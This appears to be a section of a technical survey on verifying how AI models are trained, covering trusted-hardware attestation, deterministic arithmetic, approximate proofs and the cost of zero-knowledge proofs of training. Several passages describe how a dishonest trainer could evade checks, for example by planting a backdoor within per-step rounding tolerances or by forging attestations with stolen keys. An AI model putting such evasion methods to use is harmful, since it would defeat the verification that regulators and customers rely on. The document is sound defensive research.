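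*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a remote verifier can check such a machine. When the machine starts, Intel's software hashes its contents. This hash, called the measurement, changes if one line of the training program changes. While the program runs, it can add its own data to the record, such as the hash of the model it has trained. A separate Intel component then signs the record, and the signed record is called a quote.

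The regulator checks that the signature comes from a genuine Intel processor and that the measurement matches the program it approved. It also looks for a random number it sent beforehand, which shows that the lender has not reused an old quote.

Training a large model also needs GPUs. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode, in which the GPU signs a report on its firmware and settings. The virtual machine checks this report and agrees on encryption keys with the GPU, so that data stays encrypted as it moves between them. The hardware can also encrypt links between GPUs.

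### What an attestation of training contains

In *PAL\*M*, the quote for a training run includes:

- the measurement of the virtual machine
- hashes of the dataset, the training settings, the architecture and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens
- a hash of the trained model
- the GPU's signed report

If the lender has already published a hash of its dataset, the regulator can check that the quote contains the same hash. These are ordinary hashes rather than hiding commitments, so someone who guesses that the lender used a particular public dataset could use them to confirm it.

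Large datasets stay on disk, outside the protected memory, where the server's operator could swap records after the program has hashed them. *PAL\*M* therefore hashes each record, along with its position in the dataset, as the program reads it. Training reads the records in random order, so the program multiplies the hashes, which gives the same result in any order. For example, hashes of 3, 5 and 7 give 105, or 4 modulo 101. The real scheme uses a very large field, in which finding a different dataset with the same product is infeasible.

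Quotes can also form a chain. One quote can show that a known program turned the raw loan records into a training table, and the next can show that training used that table. Balan and colleagues found that current pipelines do not make data preparation fully verifiable, and this chain covers that step.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signing a longer list of claims, including the code and library versions, the random seeds and the type of accelerator, and binding them to the model's hash. But a developer's signature shows only who made the claims. Trusted hardware adds evidence that the named program ran.

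### How much it slows training

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) timed training on a server with eight B200 GPUs, with and without confidential mode. Both work at Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in showing a small slowdown.

| Model | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
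| 41 billion weights, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Almost all of the extra time is spent encrypting traffic between the GPUs, while the arithmetic runs at full speed. Answering queries with a finished model took 1% to 3% longer in a well-configured system. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found a performance loss of 4% to 8% on the older H100.

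In *PAL\*M*, computing the hashes for the quote added less than 11% to the time for common operations, compared with running them on the same confidential machine without hashing. But preparing a dataset that stayed on disk took 60% longer, because the program had to hash every record as it read it. When the dataset fitted in protected memory, the difference was under 1%.

Even with both overheads, attested training takes perhaps a quarter longer than ordinary training in 16-bit arithmetic, far less than the extra time for a proof. This estimate doesn't apply to the largest models, which train on many servers at once. Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, and they note that the confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so data must take a slower route through the CPU. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how models are made, lists attestation across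 several training machines as future work.

### Re-running sampled blocks in trusted hardware

A company that sells fine-tuning may use accelerators without a confidential mode and may refuse to show the customer its model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines replay with trusted hardware for this case. Its system, AFTUNE, trains on ordinary GPUs and later re-runs selected pieces of training in a TEE on the provider's CPUs. The customer learns only whether each piece passed, so the model stays secret.

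A CPU-based TEE has too little memory for a whole language model (the one in these tests had 16 gigabytes), so AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. For example, if each block covers four layers and eight steps, training an 8-billion-weight model with 32 layers for 128 steps produces 128 blocks.

During training, the provider stores the values that enter and leave each block and sends hashes of them to the customer. These values include the activations and gradients at the block's edges, and the weights and optimizer state before and after it. After training, the customer picks some blocks to check. For each one, the TEE loads the stored inputs, checks them against the hashes, repeats the forward pass, backward pass and weight update, and compares the results with the stored outputs.

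Each block's output has to match the next block's input. The chain starts from the customer's data and a hash of the base model, which the provider publishes before it has any contract with the customer.

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Extra training time | Storage per 2,048 samples | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| 14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
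| 14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| 8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| 8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| 8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |

Storage may be a bigger obstacle than speed. At the 14B model's storage rates, fine-tuning on 200,000 samples would require 17 to 30 terabytes. Low-rank fine-tuning doesn't help much, because the provider must still store the activations and gradients, which came to at least 115 gigabytes per 2,048 samples for the 8B model. The figures in the table are for plain gradient descent. With AdamW and blocks of four layers and eight steps, the 8B model's extra training time rose from 21% to 33%.

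Checking is slow too. The 8B model trained in just over a minute, but checking a fifth of its 128 blocks would take a single TEE about 21 minutes. Several TEEs can share the work, which uses no GPUs.

As with other sampling schemes, small changes are hard to catch. When each block covers four layers and eight steps, a customer who checks half of the blocks has only about a 50% chance of noticing that the provider altered 10% of the weights in a single step.

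AFTUNE also needs a tolerance, because the CPU's results differ slightly from the GPU's. Jin and colleagues found that planting a backdoor required weight changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. But they compared a single malicious change with the error in one block, so the result doesn't rule out an attack in which the provider adds an error within the tolerance to every block of a long run.

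### Trusting a manufacturer or trusting mathematics

Chantasantitam and colleagues prefer trusted hardware because they consider zero-knowledge proofs not efficient, scalable and versatile enough. Xia and colleagues, in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, favour proofs because anyone can check them without trusting a chip vendor.

Trusted hardware depends on secret signing keys. Anyone who obtained a valid key could sign quotes for training that never happened, and the regulator could not tell them from real ones. Researchers have published numerous attacks that leak these keys, many of them using side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long an operation takes. *PAL\*M* leaves side channels out of its threat model. Its designers checked their protocol with a formal verification tool, but they assumed that the hardware works as described.

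Physical access may be the most serious problem for a regulator. Confidential computing mainly protects a customer who rents a server and distrusts its operator. Here, the regulator distrusts the lender, which may own the server. *PAL\*M* excludes physical attacks from its threat model, such as attaching a device to the memory connections or swapping the GPU, but a lender with its own data centre would have years to attempt them. A lender that rents its servers doesn't have this access, but the regulator has to trust the cloud company not to help the lender.

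A zero-knowledge proof requires no trusted machine. Even if the lender owns all the hardware, it cannot prove a false statement as long as certain mathematical problems remain hard to solve. Cryptographers have studied most of these problems for decades.

Mistakes in the equations or the code are a more immediate danger than a mathematical breakthrough that breaks the cryptography. Sharma found a regression verifier that skipped a necessary check, and VeriLoRA's softmax and VeriML's commitments also have gaps. A dishonest prover could exploit any of these without breaking the cryptography. Trusted hardware avoids this kind of mistake because it runs the ordinary training program. However, the virtual machine also contains an operating system and drivers, which may have security holes.

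Outsiders can examine a published proof system by reading the protocol, which is how Sharma found a missing equation, but they cannot inspect the inside of a processor in the same way. However, few people have the expertise to review a proof of training, and these systems are new, so more gaps probably remain.

Like a zkPoT, an attestation cannot show whether the loans were real or how many other models the lender trained and discarded.

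### Combining attestation with proofs

Trusted hardware can provide evidence of where training data came from, which a zero-knowledge proof cannot establish by itself. Balan and colleagues describe cameras that sign photographs with keys stored in tamper-resistant chips. A zero-knowledge proof could then show that a model was trained on the signed photographs without revealing them. However, cropping or resizing a photograph breaks its signature, so the pipeline would also need evidence for each edit.

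*Training Witnesses* uses a proof for only a small part of the work. A program running next to the training code keeps a signed record of every step and replays a random selection of them. The regulator has to trust only this recording program, which mostly computes hashes. In the stricter version, the program runs in a zkVM, so the regulator also gets a proof that it ran correctly. The faster version replaces the zkVM with obfuscated software and assumes that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate it. This is a weaker basis for trust than a proof or a secure processor, because the trainer fully controls the computer.

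The program records the weights quickly by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashing the much smaller result. For example, with two weights and the direction (0.6, 0.8), changing only one weight always changes the result. The trainer could hide a change only by altering both, such as by adding 0.4 to the first and subtracting 0.3 from the second. In a large matrix, a hidden change has to affect many weights, which makes it easier for a replay to detect. On a model with 2 billion weights, recording the weights this way added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

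A lender could also attest the entire run and prove a random sample of its steps. If the hardware were secure, the attestation would cover every step, including a single false update that the sample would probably miss. If someone had stolen a signing key, the sampled proofs would still expose cheating on a large scale. The extra proving time would depend on the size of the sample rather than the length of the run. However, the proofs would have to reproduce the GPU's floating-point results to describe the same training as the attestation, and most existing proofs of training use fixed-point numbers.

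## Where the views part: does the proof describe the run the hardware performed?

Trusted hardware attests to whatever arithmetic the GPU used, which for large models is 16- and 32-bit floating point. Most zero-knowledge proofs of training cover a fixed-point computation instead. If the lender trains in floating point and then proves a fixed-point version of the run, the proof describes a second model with slightly different weights.

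One way to remove the mismatch is to train in fixed point from the start, as Waiwitlikhit and colleagues did in ZkAudit, so that the proof describes the run the hardware performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead want proofs about the floating-point run itself, to show that particular GPUs performed a particular sequence of operations.

This disagreement is partly about what the proof is for. The lender's regulator wants to know where a credit model came from, so the lender can deploy the fixed-point model it proved, whatever else its GPUs computed. A regulator enforcing a limit on computing power needs to know what the GPUs computed, and would learn nothing from a separate run made only for the proof. But even a developer who only needs to certify a model will avoid fixed point if it makes the model much worse.

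### Why the order of addition matters

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. In the 16-bit format FP16, the largest number is 65,504, and its nearest neighbour is 32 away. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, add three numbers in two ways:

(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1

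65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the bracket should give −65,503, but FP16 cannot represent that number, so the processor rounds it back to −65,504. In a finite field, both orders give the same answer.

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads and then combines their partial sums. In some programs the order depends on which threads finish first, so two runs on the same GPU can give different results. The number of records processed together can also change how the software splits the sum, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

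Different chips also add numbers in different ways. Badash and colleagues worked out how NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices, add up 16 products. An A100 adds the first eight to the running total and then adds the other eight, while an H100 adds all 16 at once. Both line the numbers up with the largest one and cut off any digits that don't fit. Suppose the first two products are 1,048,576 and −1,048,576, the ninth is about 0.001, and the rest are zero. By this description, an A100 cancels the large numbers before adding the small one, so the result is about 0.001. An H100 lines the small number up with the large ones and cuts off all its digits, so the result is 0.

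### Training in arithmetic that a proof can handle

ZkAudit's fixed-point models came within one percentage point of floating-point accuracy, but its image classifiers were small enough to run on a phone. The best evidence for larger models comes from a training run without a zero-knowledge proof. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens and published everything, so anyone can re-run any step and get exactly the same bits.

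Most of the model's matrix products multiply 8-bit integers and add the results as 32-bit integers. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, and the longest sums have 16,384 terms, so no total exceeds about 268 million. A 32-bit integer can hold values up to about 2.1 billion. These sums are therefore exact, and the order of addition doesn't affect them.

The integer model's loss ended about 0.2 higher than that of the same architecture trained in BF16, the 16-bit format most developers use, and the gap was still widening slowly. That gap is large, since an eightfold increase in training data, from 50 billion to 400 billion tokens, lowered the integer model's own loss on unseen text by 0.2.

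Some problems appeared only in long runs. A learned scale for the 8-bit weights drifted until, after about 2,000 steps, the gradients in the first block exceeded 1,000. In another early run, 8-bit attention produced zero gradients for one set of weights, which caused the overall gradient to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens. Donaghy and colleagues fixed both problems, but the published tests of fixed-point training were much shorter and might not have revealed either.

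The training also still uses floating point for softmax, normalization and the optimizer, so a proof of this run would have to deal with rounding there. The matrix products would be much easier to handle. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that Freivalds' test, which checks whether AB equals C by multiplying both by a random vector, would work directly on 8-bit training with 32-bit sums. The test fails on floating-point products because the two sides round differently even when C is what the GPU should have produced.

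On 48 GPUs, the reproducible software ran about a fifth as fast as standard software. But much of that slowdown comes from making results identical across chips from different manufacturers, which a developer doesn't need if it is proving training runs done on its own hardware.

### Proving floating-point operations exactly

A circuit can also include the rounding. *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation* does this within a GKR proof, so a prover can show that 1.11 × 2.22 rounds to 2.46. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose circuits for the formats GPUs use, with BF16 inputs and 32-bit sums.

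One estimate, which has not been checked by measurement, is that each floating-point multiply-add takes about 90 equations, with a range of 50 to 150. Multiplying the significant digits and adding the exponents takes 30 to 50. Aligning the product with the running total, adding it and rounding takes another 40 to 60. In fixed point, a multiply-add needs a single field multiplication, and the prover rounds once at the end of the whole sum.

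Applying one attention matrix in Llama 3.1 405B to 2,048 tokens takes 550 billion multiply-adds, which translate into about 5 × 10¹³ equations. At the proving speed the proposal assumes, 1,024 GPUs would need about 14 hours for this one product, so the design checks only a sample of the entries.

The proposed circuit also adds products one at a time and rounds to the nearest number, as the floating-point standard prescribes. If Badash and colleagues are right, Tensor Cores do neither, so the circuit would reject honest work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a separate description for each type of chip as an open problem. The *Hawkeye* simulators could supply part of these descriptions, since they matched the GPUs on all 100,000 random 16 × 16 matrix products in one test. Adding in groups might reduce the number of equations, because the circuit could round once per group, but the 90-equation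 estimate doesn't account for this.

Exact proofs need deterministic training as well. When the developer re-runs a sampled step for the auditor, the hashes of the results have to match those it published during training. If the GPU adds numbers in a different order the second time, the results can change, and a single changed bit is enough to make an honest developer fail.

The slowdown that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured on a 7-billion-weight model grows with sequence length, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 3.9% at 4,096 and 8.2% at 8,192, mostly because of the backward pass of attention. Larger models often split each matrix across several GPUs, which then have to add up their partial results. For large transfers within one machine, the best deterministic setting cut bandwidth by 64%. A custom program could probably avoid most of that loss, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues haven't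 built one.

Hardware or software could instead keep a running total wide enough to hold every digit, so that the order of the additions doesn't change the result. For 64-bit numbers the total needs 4,288 bits, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* puts the work at several times the normal amount.

### Proofs that tolerate a small error

The remaining option is to prove that a result is close to the exact answer, whatever order the GPU performed the operations in. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) replaces the finite field with real or complex numbers. In each round, the verifier accepts if the two sides of its check differ by at most a small tolerance δ. If the prover's claimed total is wrong by more than a larger amount Δ, the verifier will probably reject it.

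Δ has to be far larger than δ because a cheating prover can shrink its error in each round. In the earlier sumcheck example, four numbers add up to 21 and the honest first message is 8 + 5x. A prover that claims 22 can send 8.5 + 5x, since 8.5 + 13.5 = 22. Whatever random point the verifier picks, the prover's next claim is off by only 0.5, half the original error. This wouldn't help the prover in a field, where a slightly wrong claim is as false as any other, but here it can reduce an error of 1 to about a billionth over 30 rounds without any luck. A lucky challenge shrinks the error further.

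For v rounds, polynomials of degree d and a set S of possible challenges, the chance of accepting such a false total is at most

vd/|S| + 2ᵛ · ((v + 1) · δ/Δ)^(1/c)

where c is roughly 2d when the challenges are complex numbers. Bitan and colleagues work this out for the inner product of two lists of about a billion numbers. To bring the chance down to a half, Δ must be 2¹¹¹ times δ. Getting it below one in a billion takes a factor of 2²²⁷. BF16 numbers have 8 significant bits and 32-bit ones have 24, so the prover has to compute its messages far more precisely than the GPU computed the training step.

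*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) later extended the method from single sums to whole circuits, in the manner of GKR. For any Δ and any failure rate ε, it gives a smaller threshold Δ₀. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose output is within Δ₀ of the exact one. If the output is more than Δ away, the verifier accepts it with probability at most ε, whatever the prover does. There is no guarantee for outputs between the two thresholds.

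To keep errors from building up undetected across the layers, Das and colleagues set the thresholds by working backward from the input. Suppose the last check tolerates an error of 10⁻¹², and each of three earlier reductions could shrink the error in a false claim by a factor of up to 1,000. Then only errors above 10⁻³ at the output are sure to exceed that tolerance when they reach the last check. Each extra layer adds another factor, so the number of extra digits of precision grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth.

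A GPU's 16-bit output would not fall within Δ₀ of the exact answer. To use this for training, the prover would probably have to recompute each step at high precision, prove that result, and separately show that the GPU's weights are close to it. Neither paper describes such a system. The circuits also contain only additions and multiplications, so ReLU and softmax would need approximations or a different kind of check.

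Privacy and short proofs are even further from being achieved. Bitan and colleagues say that nobody has identified polynomial commitments that stay sound under approximation. Das and colleagues have a zero-knowledge version, but its messages grow almost in proportion to the witness, which in training includes the dataset. Making the sumcheck non-interactive with Fiat–Shamir also requires many more extra bits, because the prover can retry each round in private until the error shrinks. By Bitan and colleagues' formula, keeping the chance of this below one in a billion per round in their example would take about 1,860 extra bits instead of 227.

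### Whether a tolerance lets the prover steer training

A single tolerance for the entire run would not work, because even honest repeats of the same run diverge. When Jia and colleagues replayed a whole run, the resulting model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. The tolerance therefore has to apply to each step, starting from the weights that the GPU actually produced. As in proof-of-learning, this lets a dishonest prover deviate by up to the tolerance at every step.

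An honest prover's rounding errors point in different directions and partly cancel. If they were independent, 10,000 of them would add up to about 100 times a typical error. A prover that shifts every step by the full tolerance in the same direction accumulates 10,000 times the tolerance over 10,000 steps. Training can then shrink or magnify the accumulated difference. The total never exceeds 1,000 times the tolerance if each step reduces existing differences by 0.1%, but it reaches about 22 million times the tolerance after 10,000 steps if each step increases them by 0.1%. Differences can shrink this way in a regression with a convex loss and a penalty on large weights, but this isn't guaranteed for deep networks.

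The effect of a tolerance also depends on which values it applies to. BF16 numbers near 0.02, a typical size for a starting weight, are about 0.00012 apart. By the end of the *OPEN-1B* run, the learning rate was 0.000045, which is about how far its optimizer typically moves a weight in one step. A tolerance of one rounding unit on the weights would therefore be larger than the correct update. The prover could instead prove the optimizer exactly, since it takes only a few operations per weight, and allow errors only in the gradients. But Adam-type optimizers divide each gradient by its usual size, so the prover would still control the update wherever gradients are smaller than the tolerance.

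The most encouraging evidence comes from *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), which tested tolerances on finished models. It compared worst-case limits calculated from the rounding rules with limits based on measured differences between four types of GPU. For transformers, the measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. Attacks that altered intermediate values within the worst-case limits succeeded up to 2.4% of the time on an 8-billion-weight model. Within the measured limits, no attack succeeded, even with those limits tripled. But each attack could alter only one pass through the model, while a dishonest trainer would have thousands of steps and could aim all of them at the same hidden behaviour.

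### What would settle it

Integer training needs to be tested against BF16 training on the same data, in a run at least as large as *OPEN-1B* where softmax, normalization and the optimizer also use provable arithmetic. If the 0.2 gap closed, a developer who only wants to certify a model would have little reason to prove floating-point operations.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a target for exact floating-point proofs of proving backpropagation for a transformer with at least a million weights and matching the GPU's gradients bit for bit. Meeting that target would also replace the estimate of 90 equations with a measurement.

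Tolerances need to be tested with an attack on a complete training run. Researchers could set the limits just wide enough for several types of honest GPU to pass, let an attacker choose every error within them, and see whether the attacker can plant a backdoor over tens of thousands of steps. A successful attack would rule out those limits, but a failed one would be weaker evidence that they are safe, since a better attacker might succeed. A regulator would therefore eventually want a theorem that bounds how much any sequence of permitted errors can change the model. A bound on the weights may be enough for convex regression, but deep networks would need a bound on the model's behaviour, because honest runs already end with very different weights.

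## Where the views part: what proving costs, and whether it can reach large models

Most provers avoid floating-point arithmetic, but even a fixed-point proof takes far longer to generate than the training it covers. No published system has proved every step of pre-training for a model with a billion weights. Some expect better protocols and hardware to make full proofs practical for large models, while others consider them infeasible.

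### Published systems side by side

The figures below come from each system's designers and cover deep networks only. A dash marks a missing figure.

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Hardware | Proving time per step | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* (2023) | Fully connected, 10M weights | 16 steps of 64 images | A100 | 0.84 s | 0.9 kB per step, plus 61 kB of commitments | 0.84 s per step |
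| Kaizen (2024 preprint) | VGG-11, 10M weights | All steps so far, 16 images each | – | 22 min | 1.36 MB | 0.1 s |
| ZkAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2 | One step on one image | Rented server | 47.5 s | 9 kB | 0.01 s |
| SUMMER (2025) | Recurrent, 12M weights | All steps so far | – | 70 s | 165 kB | 0.02 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) | Rank-8 adapter, base model unnamed | One step on 2,048-token inputs | Two to four 80 GB GPUs | 16.8 s | 220 kB | 0.008 s |
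| VeriLoRA (2026) | Adapter on a 13B model | One step on one example | A100 | 249 s | – | 3.7 s |
| VeriDP (2026) | ResNet-18, 11M weights | Private training, 32 images per step | One CPU core | 258 s | 4 kB | A few ms |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Qwen2.5, 1.5B weights | A score on 512 tokens | A100 | 42 s (no training step) | 19.9 MiB | 0.42 s |

These times can't be used to rank the systems. zkLLMPoT proves only a forward pass, and VeriDP's time may leave out the gradients. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* can't be compared with the others without the size of its base model. Even Kaizen and SUMMER, the closest match, handle different kinds of network. Xia and colleagues give a similar warning about their own list of reported performance figures, because the systems also differ in security level, number format and input length.

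### From steps to whole runs

One training pass over 50,000 images in batches of 16 takes 3,125 steps. At the preprint's 22 minutes a step, proving that pass with Kaizen would take about 48 days. The conference version is faster, at about 18 minutes a step including commitments, and would take about 40 days. Image classifiers usually train for many passes, and proving a hundred would take 13 years at the preprint's speed. zkDL could prove one pass over the same images in 11 minutes, though for a simpler network.

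Checking training by replaying it takes much less compute than proving it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* applied its replay method to the task in Kaizen's benchmark and reports that the method was 220 times as efficient per step as Kaizen, although it relies on a third party to re-run the training.

For low-rank fine-tuning, proving a thousand VeriLoRA steps at 249 seconds each would take 2.9 days. With one example per step, the run would cover at most about two million tokens. If each step had 64 examples and batching saved no time, proving the same thousand steps would take six months.

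### Where the time goes

Xia and colleagues measured how six provers spend their time. One part is witness generation, in which the prover recomputes the model over the finite field. The rest goes mainly to commitments, openings, lookups and sumcheck. The designers of *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* published a similar breakdown of their own. The largest cost differs from one prover to the next:

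| Prover and task | Largest cost identified | Share of proving time |
|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA, fine-tuning a 7B model, 64 tokens | Openings | 47% |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Witness generation | About 35% |
| zkLLM, forward pass of a 7B model, 1,024 tokens | Openings | 36% |
| zkLLM, same model, 2,048 tokens | Witness generation | 44% |
| Expander, one transformer block | Sumcheck | 80–85% |
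| ZKTorch, two-layer block | Commitments | 56% |

Input length can change which steps take the most time within a single prover. Attention's part of the witness grows with the square of the input length, while the time to open the fixed weights stays the same. In VeriLoRA, openings fall from 47% of the prover's time at 64 tokens to 26% at 2,048, while witness generation rises from 4% to 16%. Lookups take 27% to 39% across this range.

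The operations also have different bottlenecks. On an A100, how fast the chip could issue integer instructions limited sumcheck, and memory speed limited the encoding step in hash-based commitments. Lookups were slow because groups of threads had to wait for one another. Faster memory would therefore speed up the encoding but do little for sumcheck or lookups.

Moving data took at most 8% of the proving time in every case Xia and colleagues measured. Memory capacity was a bigger problem, because slow data transfer only delays a proof, while a prover can't run at all if its working data doesn't fit in memory. The longest fine-tuning test on a 13-billion-weight model needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte card has. DeepProve, a prover for language models, ran out of memory on the same size of card with a model of only 270 million weights, because the model has a large vocabulary. It finished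 on an 80-gigabyte card, but its use of main memory rose from 60 gigabytes at 64 tokens to 260 gigabytes at 1,024.

Ordinary software improvements may not help much. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM, including keeping intermediate values on the GPU instead of writing them to disk. Some changes saved a second or two and others added as much, so the total fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

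### The 500,000-times estimate

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most pessimistic published figure, a rough estimate that zero-knowledge proofs multiply the computation by 500,000. This RAND working paper is about how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. The estimate is one reason why none of the six layers of verification it proposes, which range from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, relies on such proofs.

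zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove an inference by a 13-billion-weight model on an A100. Baker and colleagues assumed in a footnote that this proof covered a single token. The same kind of card can generate 668 tokens a second without a proof, so proving a token would take about 536,000 times as long as generating it (803 × 668).

But Xia and colleagues list the 803 seconds as the time for a pass over 2,048 tokens, or 0.39 seconds per token, which lowers the overhead to a factor of about 260. That is probably too low, because a model can process a prompt faster than it can generate text. The pass requires about 27 trillion multiplications, which would take an A100 at least 0.17 seconds, so the overhead could be as high as a factor of 4,700.

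The estimate also concerns inference, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite it as the overhead for training and say their own design has about five orders of magnitude less. Much of that difference comes from the error in the token count, and more comes from proving only sampled steps.

Applied to a training run that costs $100 million, the competing figures give:

| Overhead | Basis | Cost of proving the whole run |
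|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | zkLLM, counted as one token | $50 trillion |
| 4,700 | zkLLM, against the A100's top speed | $470 billion |
| 1,000 | VeriLoRA's fine-tuning steps on long inputs | $100 billion |
| 260 | zkLLM, against 668 tokens a second | $26 billion |

In these sums, an hour of proving is assumed to cost as much as an hour of training. Correcting the estimate makes the proof hundreds or thousands of times cheaper, but even the lowest figure is far more than any developer would pay to certify one model. The pessimists' conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the error. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a typical overhead of 1,000 times or more and still concludes that full proofs of machine-learning models appear infeasible.

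### What faster provers have achieved

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) takes the opposite view, calling verifiable AI "already within reach". It describes a framework for proving the outputs of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, using a prover that runs on ordinary processors. This shows that the method can handle a very large model, but because the framework covers only inference, it doesn't show that proving the model's training would be practical.

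Several kinds of improvement could lower the cost, but most of the large gains come from tests that didn't involve training:

| Improvement | Reported gain | Where shown |
|---|---|---|
| Recursion designed for training | 43 times as fast as generic recursion (Kaizen) | Training, 10M weights |
| Circuits designed for training | 94 times cheaper than the next method (ZkAudit) | Training, small image classifiers |
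| Proving 16 steps together | 7 times as fast (zkDL) | Training, 10M weights |
| Reusing commitments to fixed weights | Saves 232 s per step on a 7B model | Low-rank fine-tuning |
| Smaller field and hash-based commitments | 1.5 times as fast | Forward pass of one transformer block |
| GPU tensor cores | 36 times as fast as ordinary GPU code | Generic proofs |
| Google's TPU chips | Up to 10 times as fast | One isolated operation |
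| Custom chips | 5 to 46 times as fast as GPUs | Mostly generic circuits, some simulated |

In the ZkAudit comparison, proving a fine-tuning run costs $282 with one method and $26,637 with the other, even though the more expensive method leaves out softmax. These gains on training are real, but the designers' current proving times already include them.

A smaller field helps because a GPU can multiply 31-bit numbers directly, while a 256-bit multiplication takes many operations. Using tensor cores takes this further by building field arithmetic from the low-precision matrix products that GPUs perform fastest. But the 1.5-fold gain in the table came from changing the field and the commitments together, so it doesn't show how much the smaller field contributed. The new version also produced a proof seven times as large.

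Commitments can't be reused in pre-training because every weight changes at every step. Parallel proving still works there, but it reduces only the elapsed time, not the total computation.

Custom chips show the largest speedups, with some designs more than a thousand times as fast as a CPU. Their advantage over GPUs, which large-model provers already use, is much smaller. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty accelerators of all kinds. Designers had tested only three of them on neural networks, all convolutional, and had built none around lookups. Xia and colleagues warn that proof systems change so quickly that a chip built for one generation may be obsolete before it ships.

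A developer also cannot multiply these gains together. Openings take 26% of the proving time in VeriLoRA at 2,048 tokens, so removing them entirely would make the whole proof only 1.35 times as fast. In Chimera, a GPU system, making sumcheck eight times as fast made the whole proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. If VeriLoRA's witness generation stayed at its present speed, the whole proof could never become more than about six times as fast, however much the other parts improved.

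The best recent evidence for the optimists comes from the company Attestable, which reports proving 53 tokens a second on one H100 for a model with 31 billion weights. That is about 1.6 trillion multiplications a second on a card that can perform roughly 500 trillion, an overhead of about 300 times. On the same measure, zkLLM's overhead in 2024 was 4,700 times. Attestable's prover covers only inference, and it works directly on 8-bit integer matrix products, so a developer could benefit from it only if the model tolerates that format.

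### What a billion-weight run would take

*OPEN-1B*, the integer-trained language model with 1.61 billion weights, is a realistic example for estimating the cost. Training it on 400 billion tokens takes about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly one year on a single A100 at 40% of its top speed. If proving takes 1,000 times as much computation as training, proving every step would take about 1,000 years on one card, or one year on 1,000 cards. At an assumed $2 per card per hour, the training would cost about $17,500 and the proof about $17.5 million.

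A well-funded developer could pay that, so a full proof for a model of this size is expensive but possible. Provers would have to become about 1,000 times cheaper to run for the proof to cost no more than the training, and 10,000 times cheaper to keep the extra cost to 10%. The same factors apply to a $100 million run, but proving it today would cost $100 billion.

The overhead of 1,000 comes from low-rank fine-tuning of a larger model, so it may be too low here. VeriLoRA's proving time rose by only 29% when the model grew from 7 to 13 billion weights, because the number of intermediate values grows more slowly than the number of weights. Smaller models therefore tend to have a higher overhead, perhaps 2,000 or more for a model the size of *OPEN-1B*.

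Changing every weight at each step would matter less than in fine-tuning with small batches. At VeriLoRA's rate, committing to 1.61 billion weights and AdamW's two running averages would take about 160 seconds. If each step processed a million tokens, proving the rest of the step would take about 21 hours, so the commitments would add less than 1%. Memory would also be manageable if the prover handled one sequence at a time and then proved that it had summed the gradients correctly. But nobody has built a prover that does all this for a billion-weight transformer.

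The fall from 4,700 to 300 in about two years is a fourfold improvement per year. If training provers started at 1,000 and improved at that rate, a full proof would take as much computation as training after about five years, and a tenth as much after less than seven. That projection rests on two inference systems from different teams, and the easiest improvements may already have been made. Xia and colleagues propose a shared benchmark with fixed models, input lengths and training steps, which would show whether training provers are improving at close to this rate.

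Until then, a developer with a limited budget has to choose which steps to prove. With a proving overhead of 1,000 times and 400,000 training steps of a million tokens each, spending an extra 10% on proofs would cover only 40 steps. If 1% of all steps were bad, 40 steps chosen at random would have a 33% chance of including a bad one.
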